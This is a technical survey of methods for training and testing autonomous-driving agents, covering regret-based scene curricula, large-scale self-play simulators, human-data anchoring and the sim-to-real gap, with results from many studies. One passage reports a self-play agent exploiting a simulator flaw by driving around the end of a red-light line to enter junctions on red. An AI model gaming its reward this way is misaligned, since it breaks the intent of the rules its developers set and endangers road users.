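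*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures what fraction of the range of possible scenarios is dangerous for the agent, so it doesn't need to estimate how likely each scenario is. This method needs no traffic recordings and can be useful for comparing two agents. But it counts rare events as much as everyday ones, so the result can't be read as a crash rate.

A tester who wants a crash rate can check how much it depends on the assumed probabilities by reweighting the same runs with a different $p(s)$, for example one in which close cut-ins are three times as common. This requires a record of how likely the test was to choose each manoeuvre, but no new simulations. The range of resulting crash rates often shows the uncertainty better than the narrow interval around any one of them.

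## Choosing which scenes to train on

One way to improve a driving agent is to change the scenes it trains on. The simplest method is domain randomization, in which the training program draws a random scene before each run from a wide range of roads, traffic and other settings. In the PGDrive experiments, agents trained in much this way, and the variety helped them drive on new roads.

Drawing scenes at random also wastes a lot of practice. Reinforcement learning compares runs that went well with runs that went badly, so an agent learns little from a scene if every run in it ends the same way. Suppose an agent always succeeds in 900 of 1,000 scenes, always fails in 60, and sometimes succeeds in the other 40. Only 4% of its runs take place in scenes that produce both successes and failures. The waste is smaller in CarRacing, where the agent earns points for every tile it reaches, because even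 a run that ends badly contains better and worse stretches of driving.

### Regret instead of difficulty

In unsupervised environment design, a part of the training program called the teacher chooses scenes based on the agent's current performance.

An obvious rule would be to pick the scenes in which the agent gets the lowest return, meaning the total reward for a run. But the lowest return often comes from a scene that nobody could drive. The teacher therefore looks for the largest regret, which is the best achievable return minus the agent's own. If $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the average return of agent $\pi$ in scene $\theta$, then

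$$\text{regret}_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_\theta(\pi') - V_\theta(\pi).$$

Take three imaginary scenes:

| Scene | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Roundabout | 95 | 40 | 55 |
| Road with a wall across it | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A teacher that maximizes regret chooses the roundabout, whereas one that minimized the agent's return would choose the wall, where the agent has nothing left to learn. The regret-maximizing teacher also tends to choose the easiest scenes that the agent can't yet drive, because the best achievable return is usually higher in an easy scene than in a hard one. As the agent masters these scenes, its regret on them falls and the teacher moves on to harder ones.

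In practice, nobody knows the best achievable return, so every method has to estimate it.

### PAIRED

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) makes the estimate with a second agent. The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants to train, and the antagonist is a rival that learns on the same scenes. Each round has four steps:

1. The teacher, itself a neural network, builds a scene. In CarRacing, it places up to 12 control points one at a time.
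2. Both agents drive the scene.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's return from the antagonist's and uses the difference as the regret.
4. Both agents train to raise their own returns, and the teacher trains to raise the difference.

The teacher gets no reward for an undrivable scene, because both agents fail in it. But it also gets none for a drivable scene that the antagonist hasn't mastered, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. The teacher's own learning problem is hard because it makes a dozen or more choices before it gets a single reward, and both agents keep changing while it learns.

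### Prioritized Level Replay

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) takes scenes from a random generator and stores the most useful ones. Before each run, it randomly selects either a new scene or a stored one. After the run, it updates the scene's score. When the store is full, a new scene can replace the lowest-priority one only if the new scene has a higher score.

The score estimates regret from the agent's own predictions of how much reward it will collect, which it learns to make while learning to drive. One version averages the amounts by which a run goes better than predicted. Another subtracts the predicted return from the highest return the agent has ever had in the scene, so a record of 700 and a prediction of 400 give a regret of 300. Both can miss regret in a scene where a good driver would do well but the agent has always done badly.

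Scores go out of date as the agent improves, so the program also favours scenes it hasn't replayed for a while. The probability of replaying scene $i$ is

$$P_i = (1-\rho)\,S_i + \rho\,C_i,$$

where $S_i$ depends on the scene's score and $C_i$ on the time since its last run. In the CarRacing experiments described below, $\rho$ was 0.7, so waiting time counted for more than the score.

Robust PLR is the same as PLR except that the agent learns only from replayed scenes. It still drives new random scenes so that the program can score them. With an even split between new and replayed scenes, half of its driving isn't used for training. The reason for training only on replayed scenes comes from the theory.

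### The minimax-regret guarantee

Suppose training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither the agent nor the teacher could do better by changing its behaviour alone. The agent's highest regret in any scene is then as low as any policy could make it:

$$\pi \in \arg\min_{\pi'} \max_{\theta}\ \text{regret}_\theta(\pi').$$

The teacher chooses the scenes with the most regret, so the agent could gain by switching to any policy with lower worst-case regret. If some policy can drive every drivable scene well, the agent will also drive them all well.

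The guarantee applies to PAIRED and robust PLR. In ordinary PLR, training on random scenes favours policies that do well on average but neglect rare, hard scenes. If a share $p$ of the training comes from replayed scenes, the agent's worst-case regret can exceed the minimum by up to $2(1-p)$ times the full range of returns, according to *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. At $p = 0.5$ this is the whole range, so the bound gives no guarantee.

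Even for robust PLR, no theorem guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium. The proof also assumes that the teacher uses the true regret, whereas real programs use estimates. The worst case covers only scenes the generator can make.

### The Formula One test

In 2021, *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* compared the methods in CarRacing. Agents trained for 5 million steps on generated tracks, then drove 20 Formula One circuits that the generator cannot produce. The average scores, from ten trained agents per method, were:

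| How the program chose training tracks | Average score |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 19 |
| PAIRED combined with replay | 293 |
| At random | 341 |
| PLR | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 534 |

Reaching every tile earns 1,000 points, and the time penalty on these circuits is at most 195 points on average. With a score of 534, the agents therefore covered at most about 73% of the track, so even the best method produced unreliable drivers.

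Training on random tracks worked well for such a simple method, partly because the tracks sometimes contain hairpins like those on real circuits. Robust PLR beat ordinary PLR although it learned from half as many runs. On many circuits, its lowest score in ten attempts was also higher than the other methods' lowest scores, as it should be for a method aimed at the worst case.

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) investigates why PAIRED failed. Early in training, the teacher found tracks on which the antagonist did better than the protagonist, and the protagonist never caught up. The difference in returns stayed large even on very simple tracks, so the teacher could get a high reward without building harder ones. By the end of training, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove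 easily.

Mediratta and colleagues fixed PAIRED with two changes. They rewarded the teacher and both agents for varying their choices, which raised the score from 26 to 498. When they also had the two agents imitate each other, the score rose to 641, compared with 531 for robust PLR. PAIRED had therefore failed because of its training process, which never got near the equilibrium where its guarantee applies.

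Both papers chose their training settings based on scores on the Italian, Singaporean and German circuits, which are among the 20 test circuits. Without those three, the averages are 340 for random tracks, 525 for robust PLR and 639 for the repaired PAIRED, so the ranking stays the same. But settings that suit three Formula One circuits may also suit the other 17, and the more elaborate methods had more settings to adjust, so this tuning may have helped them more.

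### CL4AD: choosing among recorded scenes

Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, apply PLR to Waymo's traffic recordings in the GPUDrive simulator. Their method, CL4AD, was published in August 2026. One policy controls all the cars in a scene, and the program chooses among as many as 80,000 scenes. They tried seven scores:

| Type | What the score measures |
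|---|---|
| Regret | Average size of the agent's prediction errors |
| Regret | The same, counting only outcomes better than predicted |
| Regret | Highest return so far minus predicted return |
| Success | $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of cars that reach their goals |
| Success | The same, counting only cars that arrive without crashing or leaving the road |
| Realism | Distance from the recorded drivers' paths |
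| Realism | Difference from the recorded drivers' actions |

The quantity $p(1-p)$ is called learnability. It is highest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. At $p = 0.95$ it is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$, about a fifth as much, and it is zero if all the cars arrive or none do.

Learnability can favour scenes for the wrong reason. If one car fails in a scene with two cars, the success rate $p$ is 0.5, but if one fails in a scene with twenty, $p$ is 0.95. One failure therefore gives the emptier scene about five times the score. Koprulu and colleagues found that the success scores shifted towards scenes with few cars as training went on, while the regret scores shifted towards dense traffic. A scene in which half of the cars have impossible goals would also keep the maximum score after the other cars had mastered it, whereas its true regret would fall to zero.

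With 1,000 training scenes, CL4AD reached a 99% success rate on test scenes a billion steps earlier than drawing scenes at random did. This cut the training time by 77%, from roughly 39 hours to 9 at the reported pace of 2 billion steps in 60 hours. Scoring the scenes added about 1% to the training time. With 10,000 scenes, the best scores cut the number of steps by more than 55%, and with 80,000 scenes, learnability cut it by 72%.

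At the largest scale, however, a fixed rule that favours scenes with many vehicles did as well as CL4AD without using any information about the agent's performance. The rule didn't match CL4AD on the smaller sets, so a developer couldn't have known in advance that it would work.

CL4AD favors high-scoring scenes only mildly. It ranks the scenes by score and gives the scene at rank $k$ a weight of $k^{-1/\beta}$. Earlier work typically set $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1, and at 1 the top scene is 1,000 times as likely to be chosen as the scene at rank 1,000. Koprulu and colleagues got the best results with $\beta$ at 2 or 4, and at 4 the top scene is only 5.6 times as likely to be chosen. One reason the milder preference works better is that scores go out of date quickly when one policy drives all the cars, since an improvement for one car can create a new conflict for another.

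The 99% success rate comes from an easy test. The public test recordings are so short that each car's goal is only about a second's drive away, which leaves little time to crash. Koprulu and colleagues also picked the scene-selection settings based on how quickly agents succeeded in testing, and trained only two agents per method at the largest scale.

Another test, with more worrying results, compared the finished agents with recorded drivers while the other road users followed their recordings. Random drawing scored 0.80 out of 1 for how closely the agents matched people in staying on the road, while the CL4AD versions scored between 0.42 and 0.65. People seldom leave the road, so the agents that learned faster probably left it more often.

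### Automatic curricula in CARLA

A program can also edit scenes, whereas PLR can only reuse them. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) trained a camera-driven agent at CARLA intersections without traffic lights. Their program stores up to 1,000 scenes with high estimated regret. After the agent has practised in some of these scenes, the program makes two random changes to each of those, such as adding a parked car or moving the goal, and keeps the new version if its estimated regret is high enough.

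The success rates at intersections kept out of training were:

| Traffic density | Fixed training scenes | Random scenes | Chosen and edited scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 71% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 31% | 55% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 35% | 56% |

In light and medium traffic, most of the improvement over fixed scenes came from randomization alone. Choosing scenes mattered most in the densest traffic, but the agent still collided in 44% of runs there. The paper does not report how many times each method was trained, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

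*Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, had mixed results. The study varied the other drivers' behaviour from helpful to hostile. Traffic became harder when the agent succeeded in more than 75% of runs and easier when it succeeded in fewer than 25%. In CARLA's ordinary traffic at new intersections, the agent trained this way succeeded in 72% of runs and collided in 21%, compared with 76% and 3% for an agent trained only in ordinary traffic.

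In ordinary traffic, the curriculum agent's collision rate was seven times as high as the other agent's, although the paper describes the curriculum agent as safer. The curriculum made the agent more assertive. It drove faster (2.2 m/s against 1.35 m/s) and never ran out of time, whereas the other agent often waited until every car had left the intersection. The curriculum did not make the agent more robust to hostile drivers, as the two agents had almost the same success rate in the most hostile traffic (40% and 41%).

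### Faster learning and final robustness

Choosing scenes can clearly speed up learning. Whether it makes the final agent more robust is much less certain, because an agent that learns faster will be ahead whenever the experiment stops early. In the densest traffic of the first CARLA study, choosing scenes gave a lead of 38 percentage points after a million updates but only 21 after two million, so the agent trained on random scenes might have caught up with more training. In CL4AD's main experiment, the agent trained on randomly drawn scenes also reached 99%.

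A better random generator can also remove much of the advantage. In maze experiments reported alongside the Formula One test, PLR clearly beat random drawing when each maze had up to 25 wall blocks. With up to 50 blocks, the random mazes were varied enough that agents trained on them solved almost all the test mazes after 500 million steps, as did agents trained with the replay methods. An earlier comparison that favoured PAIRED had used only 25 blocks for random drawing.

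*Lamarck's Driving School* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a more careful comparison in MetaDrive, training five agents per method for 300,000 steps each, starting from the same 400 Waymo recordings. One method used the recordings unchanged, another moved from easy scenes to hard ones, and a third followed a schedule from an evolutionary search. The search kept the training scenes that led to the best driving on 100 selection scenes, separate from the final test scenes.

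On 100 new Waymo scenes, the agents succeeded in 79.6% of runs with plain recordings, 81.0% with the easy-to-hard order and 85.4% with the evolved schedule. The 1.4-point difference between the first two has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it could easily be chance, but the evolved schedule's lead over plain recordings is too large to be easily explained that way. On 83 nuScenes scenes, that lead was 3.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.5, and the collision rates were almost the same (21.9% with the evolved schedule versus 22.2% with plain recordings). Finding the schedule took 3 million training steps, ten times as many as the agents in the comparison were trained for, though other agents can reuse it.

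Ye and colleagues kept their final test scenes out of every earlier decision, including the choice of sampler settings, and a retest should do the same. Some of those scenes should come from another generator or from recordings of other places, and all of them should last long enough for an agent to get into trouble. Random sampling should use the same generator as the methods it is compared with and be tuned as carefully. The budget should count all the driving, including runs that only score a scene, the training of an antagonist, and any search for a training schedule.

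To separate training speed from final robustness, the tester has to train agents with each method until their success rate on a validation set stops rising, then compare the training time and the final results on scenes not used for training or validation. The tester has to train at least five agents independently with each method, and more if the differences between methods are small. The results should include collisions and road departures for each kind of scene, since an average could hide the rare failures that regret-based training is supposed to prevent.

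## Training by self-play in simulated traffic

Choosing better scenes is of limited use if the other drivers behave unrealistically. Recorded cars don't react to the ego vehicle, and IDM cars react in the same few ways. In self-play, copies of the agent's policy drive the other vehicles, so the traffic reacts to the agent and improves along with it.

### One policy in every vehicle

The best-known example is GIGAFLOW, a simulator that a team at Apple built for this purpose. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe a training loop that works roughly as follows:

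1. The simulator puts up to 150 road users at random places on a map and gives each a random destination.
2. It draws a random size, acceleration limit and set of reward weights for each one.
3. A single neural network chooses every road user's next action from what that road user can observe.
4. The network trains on the experience of all of them, and the improved network then drives every vehicle.

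The copies behave differently because their reward weights differ. In a collision at speed $v$ (in metres per second), a copy loses $\alpha + 0.1v$ points, where the simulator draws $\alpha$ between 0 and 3. At 5 m/s, a copy with $\alpha = 0$ loses 0.5 points, half of what it earns for reaching one waypoint, so it will take risks. A copy with $\alpha = 3$ loses 3.5 points and drives cautiously. The penalties for running a red light, leaving the road and braking hard vary in the same way. Each copy is given its own weights but not those of the others, so it can't count on another driver to give way. After training, the developer can make the same network drive carefully by setting the weights accordingly.

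Up to 5% of the road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The network doesn't train on the experience of these road users, but the drivers around them have to cope with their behavior.

Early in training, the copies leave their lanes and crash. As they improve, they reach busy junctions, where they have to merge and negotiate with each other. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested this on a highway with all lanes but one blocked. After a billion training steps, counted over all road users, the agents drove forward but rarely merged across several lanes. After 100 billion steps, they all got through reliably. But better copies also make the traffic easier in one way, because they brake for the agent's mistakes.

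### GIGAFLOW's results

A full training run covers 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving. It takes less than ten days on eight graphics processors and costs about $8,000 at the reported rate of $5 per million kilometres. GIGAFLOW saves computation by discarding the roughly 80% of steps whose outcomes were close to what the network had predicted.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of them. It averaged a driving score of 94.7 over three sets of CARLA routes, compared with 88.3 for the best rule-based expert. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, it scored 93.8, and the best rival scored 92.2. In Waymax, it collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for an agent trained by imitation.

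The three tests differed in how unfamiliar they were. GIGAFLOW trained on stretched, skewed and mirrored versions of eight CARLA maps, so its CARLA test had new traffic on largely familiar roads. nuPlan and Waymax had new roads. In both, versions of the IDM controlled how the other cars sped up and braked. Recordings of human drivers supplied only the cars' starting positions and, in Waymax, their routes, although the paper describes the traffic as recorded human drivers.

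The policy's best-known result is an average of more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. An incident is any collision, however slight, or any departure from the road, but not running a red light. The paper compares this with a US average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. Counting slight contacts hurts GIGAFLOW in this comparison, but much less than the test conditions helped it. All 50 drivers on each map were copies of the policy with the same safe settings. None were inattentive, and there were no random disturbances to their steering or speed.

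In other traffic, the same policy crashed much more often. On CARLA's Longest6 routes it had 0.08 collisions with vehicles per kilometre, or about one every 12 kilometres. CARLA's scripted traffic and pedestrians probably caused many of these collisions, but people on real roads also make mistakes. The 3 million kilometres are good evidence that copies of the policy drive safely with each other, but we can infer little from them about how the policy would drive among people.

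### An attempt to use the method in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, adapted GIGAFLOW's approach for a real car they hope to run in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes, using much smaller networks and much less simulated driving than GIGAFLOW. They tried two network designs, Deep Sets and a Transformer. Deep Sets summarizes all nearby objects of one kind before combining the kinds, while a Transformer can relate each object to every other.

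| | GIGAFLOW | Tartu, Transformer | Tartu, Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving in training | 9,500 years | 57 years | 630 years |
| Network parameters | 6 million | 638,000 | 596,000 |
| Driving score, Longest6 | 92 | 23 | 18 |
| Route completed, Longest6 | 99% | 67% | 36% |
| Vehicle collisions per km, Longest6 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Red-light violations per km, Longest6 | 0.04 | 2.82 | 0.18 |
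| Scenes with a collision, Waymax | 0.43% | 2.20% | 4.32% |

Red-light violations account for much of the Transformer's low CARLA score. Collisions contributed little, since they were almost as rare as GIGAFLOW's. Under CARLA's older scoring rule, three red-light violations cut a score to about a third of its value ($0.7^3 = 0.34$). In about 84% of the 110 violations that Sisask and colleagues examined, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red, which their simulator allowed but CARLA penalized.

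In the other 16%, the agent exploited a flaw in how the training simulator modelled red lights. A red light was a line across the lane entering the junction, and the agent lost points only for crossing it. The agent learned to pull into the oncoming lane, drive around the end of the line and enter the junction on red. GIGAFLOW modelled red lights in much the same way but had very few violations, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain the difference.

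They also built test situations on the Tartu map to find out which traffic rules the Transformer had learned without a specific reward. It turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 cases, though it often changed lanes only one to three seconds before a left turn. It treated pedestrians inconsistently, stopping for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind them in 71% and drove across in front of them in 15%.

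The agent trained by self-play did not learn that traffic on the main road has priority. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 meetings between two copies of it, one driving on a main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop line from the agents changed the outcome in only one case. Two copies can settle who goes first by speed and position because they use the same method, but a human driver on the main road would expect to go first.

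The Tartu results suggest that agents can learn to drive well among copies of themselves without learning the rules that people rely on. The two projects differed too much for this to show that GIGAFLOW's results were wrong. Sisask and colleagues also gave each training car a slightly different response to steering and acceleration. Without this variety, their agents made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where the cars handle differently.

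### Traffic that behaves unlike the agent

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, measured how much a self-play agent depends on having copies of itself around it. They put agents into 1,000 crowded scenes from Waymo's recordings and changed only the policy that drove the other cars. An agent scored zero in a scene if it caused a collision, left the road or didn't reach its goal. Otherwise its score depended on comfort and lane keeping. The averages, on a scale of 0 to 100, include:

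| Agent under test | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | Recorded traffic | Cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 59.5 | 45.1 | 37.1 | 40.1 |
| Rule-based planner (PDM) | 29.2 | 24.1 | 20.7 | 8.4 |
| Hybrid of the two | 74.0 | 57.1 | 52.4 | 39.1 |

The self-play agent did best among copies of itself, and Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to them. The scores alone don't establish this, because self-play traffic was easier for the rule-based planner too, which had never trained with it. The self-play agent's score was 24% lower in IDM traffic than in self-play traffic, and the planner's was 18% lower.

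Collision rates are better evidence. Over 100 billion training steps, the self-play agent almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of itself, but its at-fault collision rate in IDM traffic stayed about ten times as high and didn't steadily improve. More training of the same kind therefore doesn't seem to solve the problem. But this agent had one fixed set of reward weights. Distelzweig and colleagues consider GIGAFLOW's varied weights an effective but expensive remedy. They used a policy trained with varied weights to create the cautious traffic, but didn't test it as an agent in every kind of traffic.

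The hybrid uses the rule-based planner unless all 15 of the planner's proposals fail, in which case it uses the self-play agent. It performed better than either one alone in every kind of traffic except cautious traffic, perhaps because slow cars that keep giving way can block the road.

### TerraZero: procedural scenes for self-play

Another remedy is to include other kinds of road user in the training. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with procedural generation. Its simulator, from the company Applied Intuition, takes road maps from Waymo's recordings, nuPlan and CARLA, and generates everything that happens on them. MetaDrive's generator also assembles the roads.

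For each run, TerraZero places the learning agents at random, sometimes more densely than in any recording, and picks goals by following the lanes ahead of them. It hides the goal from 30% of the vehicles so that they learn to follow the road without one. As in GIGAFLOW, vehicle sizes, handling and reward weights vary. The simulator then adds scripted road users and obstacles:

- IDM cars with normal, assertive or cautious settings, which may change during the run, and cars driven by a rule-based planner
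- parked cars, buses and trucks, and groups of crashed vehicles
- roadworks with cones and workers, and loose debris
- pedestrians who cross at crosswalks, alone or in groups, or walk out in the middle of a block

Traffic lights change independently of each other. Because the scripted road users don't share the agent's policy, the agent can't rely on conventions that only its copies follow.

Wu and colleagues tested one trained policy on two benchmarks. On nuPlan's standard scenes it scored 94.2, just ahead of GIGAFLOW's 93.8. On InterPlan, which adds roadworks, accident sites, jaywalkers and difficult lane changes to nuPlan scenes, it scored 70.9. The best earlier entry, a rule-based planner, scored 63.7, and the self-play agent of Distelzweig and colleagues scored 42.1. TerraZero rarely caused collisions but was weakest on progress along the route, often getting less far than it should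 have.

Wu and colleagues credit the generated hazards for the InterPlan result. This is plausible, but the two self-play agents also differ in their rewards, networks and amount of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. TerraZero had also practised with cones, crashed cars and jaywalkers, and some of its training traffic followed the IDM, as the other cars in both benchmarks do. InterPlan is therefore a good test of new examples of these hazards, but not of a kind of hazard that the designers left out of training.

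Wu and colleagues also compared sources of maps. They trained five policies with the same random traffic but different maps: Waymo's, all of nuPlan's, those of nuPlan's US cities, those of Las Vegas alone, and five artificial CARLA towns. They tested each policy on Waymo scenes and in four nuPlan cities. Average safety scores ranged only from 0.722 to 0.740. The CARLA-trained policy scored lowest, but only slightly below policies trained on maps from hundreds of thousands of recorded scenes.

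This is good evidence that a few artificial maps can be enough if the traffic on them varies. It is consistent with the finding that agents trained on only ten recorded scenes drive badly, because a CARLA town has kilometres of road and a Waymo scene has one small patch. Wu and colleagues also attribute the transfer to the randomization, but all five policies had it, so they would have to train a policy without it to test that claim. Each policy drove only about 100 scenes per test location, too few to detect small differences.

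The most striking case was Singapore, where people drive on the left. The policy trained only on US cities scored 0.747 there for similarity to human driving, and the policy whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The agent reads lanes and their directions from the map, so it can follow them on either side of the road. A camera-driven agent would first have to work out which side to use.

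### Adding a little human driving

Self-play can also include a small amount of human driving, as Cornelisse and colleagues did in their 2026 paper. They first trained a policy, the anchor, to imitate recorded human drivers. They then trained a new agent by self-play and penalized it for differing from the anchor. With $\tau$ for the anchor and $\pi$ for the agent, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_o\!\left[\sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\ln\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right].$$

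The first term is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the human example. Suppose the anchor brakes with probability 0.9 in some situation and drives on with probability 0.1. An agent with these two probabilities reversed gets a penalty of 1.76, and one that brakes with probability 0.6 gets 0.23. The penalty applies in the situations the agent gets into, including ones that never occur in the recordings, where the anchor has to extrapolate.

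The basic reward was simply +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. In 10,000 new Waymo scenes with the other road users in log replay, the results were:

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
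| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds and made the remaining collisions milder. The share of collisions involving a change in speed of more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%, or about one collision. The success rate hardly changed, because the agent left the road more often. With only ten minutes of data, the agent did worse overall than with none.

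Part of the improvement may come from driving more slowly. The agents trained with human data took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for those trained without it. People drive less hurriedly than an agent whose reward favours arriving early, so slowing down is part of what the agent should learn. But a comparison with an ordinary self-play agent held to the same speed would show how much else it had learned. The "30 minutes" figure also excludes some human data, since the starting positions and goals in the self-play scenes came from recordings.

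Imitation by itself did worse. A model trained on 52 days of recorded driving caused collisions in 1.6% of the replayed scenes. When it drove all the cars, 6.1% of them collided, compared with 0.2% for self-play with 30 minutes of data.

### From object lists to camera images

GIGAFLOW, TerraZero and the Tartu agents are all privileged, which makes training on this scale possible. At GIGAFLOW's rate of about 1.2 million steps per second, a trillion steps take under ten days. A simulator that renders 50 camera images per second would take more than 600 years, and a thousand copies running in parallel would take more than seven months.

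One way around this is to train a privileged agent by self-play and then use it to teach a camera-driven student. The developer collects camera images with matching object lists, has the teacher choose an action based on each list, and trains the student to choose the same action from the image. The student benefits from the teacher's billions of kilometres of driving but trains on a much smaller number of images. One of the rule-based CARLA experts that GIGAFLOW outscored has already served as a teacher this way.

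The method can fail when the teacher's input includes something that the student's image doesn't show. If a child is standing behind a parked van, the teacher may brake because its input includes the child, but the student's image shows only the van. The student may then learn to brake for every van, or to ignore the example. The teacher should therefore train without the information that the student lacks. GIGAFLOW partly does this by showing each agent only the 20 nearest road users and randomly removing about half of the map points, but it doesn't model objects that hide one another. Sisask and colleagues expect to need both hidden objects and detection errors in training before their agent can drive in Tartu.

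### Variety or human example

The argument for variety is that an agent that has met every kind of driver in simulation will also cope with human drivers, who are one more kind. GIGAFLOW's benchmark results support this, as does TerraZero's realism score, which compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic. TerraZero's vehicles scored 0.740 without any human driving data. Vehicles in *SPACeR* (2025), which ties self-play to a large model of human driving, scored 0.741 but collided more often (3.6% against 0.6%). For pedestrians and cyclists, though, TerraZero scored only 0.688, compared with 0.729 for *SPACeR*.

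The argument for human data is that some rules of the road are conventions, and varying the reward won't produce the right one. If two cars reach a junction together and both go, they crash; if both wait, neither gets anywhere. Giving priority to either the main road or the side road solves the problem, and a reward for arriving safely doesn't favor one rule over the other. Self-play can settle on either, and in Tartu the agents mostly settled on the wrong one. Making some copies bolder changes how aggressively they enter gaps, but it doesn't teach them that a stop line gives the other driver priority.

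A developer can also write a convention into the reward, and for simple rules this is probably easier than collecting human data. TerraZero, for instance, penalizes cars that don't stop at stop signs. Writing the reward is harder when the rule depends on what the other driver is doing. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way properly, and they suggest learning such behaviour from people.

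Varied training therefore seems better for preparing an agent for obstacles, unusual vehicles and bad drivers, which recordings rarely contain, while human data seems better for teaching it what other drivers expect. It is still unclear how much human data would improve an already varied system, because Cornelisse and colleagues added it to self-play with a plain reward and no randomization. To test this fairly, researchers could train TerraZero's policy with and without 30 minutes of human driving data, then compare the two versions at simulated junctions where people, not recordings, control the other cars.

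## Checking simulator results against real roads

Even with people driving the other cars, a simulated junction differs from a real one. This sim-to-real gap can mislead testers, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies. A simulator can miss failures that happen on the road, which creates false confidence, or raise false alarms by producing failures that don't happen there. False confidence is more dangerous, but false alarms also do harm, because a developer who trains an agent to avoid those failures may be teaching it to handle conditions that don't exist on real roads.

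### Four parts of the gap

A simulator may contain roads and events in the wrong proportions, which testers can detect by counting them. Suppose an agent fails at 10% of roundabouts and 1% of other junctions. It fails at 1.2% of all junctions in a city where one junction in 50 is a roundabout, but at 2.3% in a simulator where one in seven is, even though it drives the same way in both. This is the easiest part of the gap between simulated and real results to correct, because testers can reweight the simulator's results to match the city's proportions, provided the simulator contains every kind of junction in the city.

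Simulated road users may also behave unlike people. One measurable difference is that an IDM car brakes far sooner than a person does when another car pulls out in front.

Testers can check a simulator's vehicle physics by having a real car and a simulated one perform the same manoeuvre and comparing how they move. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) reports that its simulator produced 3.5 to 11 times the real vehicle's peak lateral acceleration, but only about a tenth of its peak roll, the sideways lean of the body. Speed probably explains part of the difference in lateral acceleration. The simulated runs peaked at 12.8 m/s and the real ones at 5.6 m/s, and because lateral acceleration on the same curve grows with the square of speed, that would increase it by a factor of 5.2. But higher speed should also increase roll, so it can't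 explain the simulated car's smaller lean.

To check simulated sensor images, a tester can run one detector on real and simulated images of the same scenes and compare the scores. In tests by Geng and colleagues, UniAD's detection score on generated images was about half its score on real ones.

Researchers have studied these parts unevenly. Of the 235 studies, 84 deal only with perception and 51 only with the representation of the scenario, compared with 21 for vehicle motion and 15 for the behaviour of other road users. Only 61 measure more than one kind of outcome, such as image quality together with driving behaviour. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that reducing one discrepancy doesn't by itself make simulated test results match physical ones. For example, a more realistic image of a pedestrian doesn't help if the agent was already detecting the pedestrian and the simulated brakes work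 better than real ones.

### MetaDrive's tests on recorded Waymo scenes

A tester can examine the first two parts of the gap without a car by putting recorded roads and traffic into the simulator. Li and colleagues did this for MetaDrive in 2021. They imported scenes from Waymo's recordings, using up to 1,000 for training and a separate 100 for testing. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

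In the first of three experiments, Li and colleagues trained SAC agents on nine sets containing different numbers of recorded scenes. Agents with more training scenes did better on the test scenes. When the training set had more than 100 scenes, the agents did slightly better on the test scenes than on the training scenes. Li and colleagues suggest this was because people had carefully selected the test scenes, while the raw training scenes included faulty ones.

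In the second experiment, PPO agents trained on generated maps drove through the 100 Waymo test scenes. Training on more maps had improved the agents' performance on new generated maps, but not on the Waymo scenes.

The third experiment trained agents on sets of 100 scenes, of which 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% were recorded and the rest generated. As the recorded share rose, the agents succeeded more often on the Waymo test scenes. Their success rate on the training scenes fell, which suggests that the recorded scenes were harder to learn.

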